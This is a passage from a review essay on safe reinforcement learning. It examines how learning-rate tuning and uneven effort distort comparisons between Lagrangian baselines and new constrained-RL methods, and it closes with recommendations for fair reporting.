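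Tuning alone can reverse a ranking. CRAX trained four algorithms on a pushing task at several learning rates, with three seeds each. At 0.0001 their returns were 10.1, 8.5, 20.9 and 49.8. At 0.001 they were 51.4, 58.4, 60.2 and 47.7, so the fourth algorithm went from a clear first to last. Costs stayed between 24 and 26 throughout. Testing only the lower rate would have suggested that the fourth algorithm earned more than twice the return of any other.

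Equal settings therefore don't make a comparison fair. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) gave every algorithm the same network structure, number of training samples and batch size, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) took its baselines' settings from the benchmark's developers. Both are sensible precautions, but neither ensures that each method runs near its best. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* went further and repeated its test with a learning rate of 0.001 for all the baselines. PPO-Lagrangian did badly again, but its best setting may be neither of the two tested.

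Even extensive tuning can miss the settings that matter for a multiplier. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried three learning rates for its SAC-Lagrangian baseline, then several cost limits and damping values. To save computation, it used the same rate for the actor, the critics and the multiplier, although in theory the multiplier should change much more slowly. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* needed two configurations of SAC-Lagrangian, one that updates λ after each episode and one that updates it at every gradient step. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) adjusts its safety settings automatically during training and reports fewer violations with equal or higher returns. Some of the weakness in these baselines evidently comes from their settings rather than from the use of a multiplier.

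An average over scenarios can hide frequent violations in one of them, just as an average over episodes can hide a bad episode. In experiments by Bagci and colleagues, a baseline that constrained the average could meet its budget and still violate the limit almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. Their method stayed within 5 percent in every scenario and earned a reward similar to the best constrained baseline's.

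Researchers' interest in their own methods may also affect the results. All six papers with a weak baseline propose a new method, while *SafeOR-Gym* and *CRAX*, which mainly introduce benchmarks, both found a Lagrangian method strong. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers spend much more time on their own algorithm than on the baseline, and a paper whose method loses is hard to publish. People also design new methods for problems where the old ones fail, such as a limit of zero. Eleven papers are too few to separate these explanations, though I expect both play a part.

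### Hard to beat, or unusable where failures count

The argument for these methods is that they are simple and, when tuned, hard to improve on. The grid-searched PPO-Lagrangian supports this, as does TRPO-Lagrangian's first place in *SafeOR-Gym*. *PPO-EAL* (2026) reports beating the existing baselines with its own augmented Lagrangian, but also acknowledges that simple first-order Lagrangian algorithms can perform as well as other methods or better. On this view, many published improvements would shrink if the baseline had as many tuning runs as the new method.

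The main weakness of the Lagrangian baselines is that they can exceed the cost limit often during training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian with default settings exceeded it in 81 percent of training episodes on the racecar's goal task. Tuning may lower that figure, but λ still rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. If each violation can injure someone or destroy a machine, a good final policy doesn't make up for the violations during training.

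The second argument is correct, but it also rules out most of the competitors. TRPO with ADRC still exceeded the limit in 34 percent of training episodes on the same racecar task. Wagner and colleagues assume training in simulation, and their finished policies were unsafe in 21 to 34 percent of episodes on the push and goal tasks. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment. The method of Bagci and colleagues comes closer to safe training because it restricts the policy to plans that a learned risk model accepts, but 4 percent of its training missions still broke a limit.

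An agent can also have a perfect safety record because it declines to act. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a plan fails no more than 5 percent of the time. An agent that avoids every risky plan never collects those trials. Because it declines to act each time, its record looks the same as that of an agent facing a problem with no safe solution.

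A tuned Lagrangian method is a reasonable first choice for training in simulation and a baseline that new work should have to beat. For learning on equipment where a failure would be unacceptable, it and most of the other methods in the table need a separate safeguard.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would give every algorithm the same number of tuning runs and report that number and the ranges searched. For the Lagrangian baselines, it would also report the library and the multiplier's optimizer, learning rate and starting value. It would test several limits, as Spoor and colleagues recommend, and include a limit of zero only if the application requires it.

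The results would include the final policy's return and cost for each seed, the total cost accumulated during training, and the share of episodes over the limit. If the task has distinct scenarios, results for the worst one should be reported separately. Learning curves should run long enough to show whether a slow baseline is still improving.

Retraining the Lagrangian baseline once more, with its limit set to the new method's final cost, and comparing the returns would settle many of the disputes above. For example, if a new method finishes with a cost of 12 under a limit of 25, the baseline would be retrained with a limit of 12.
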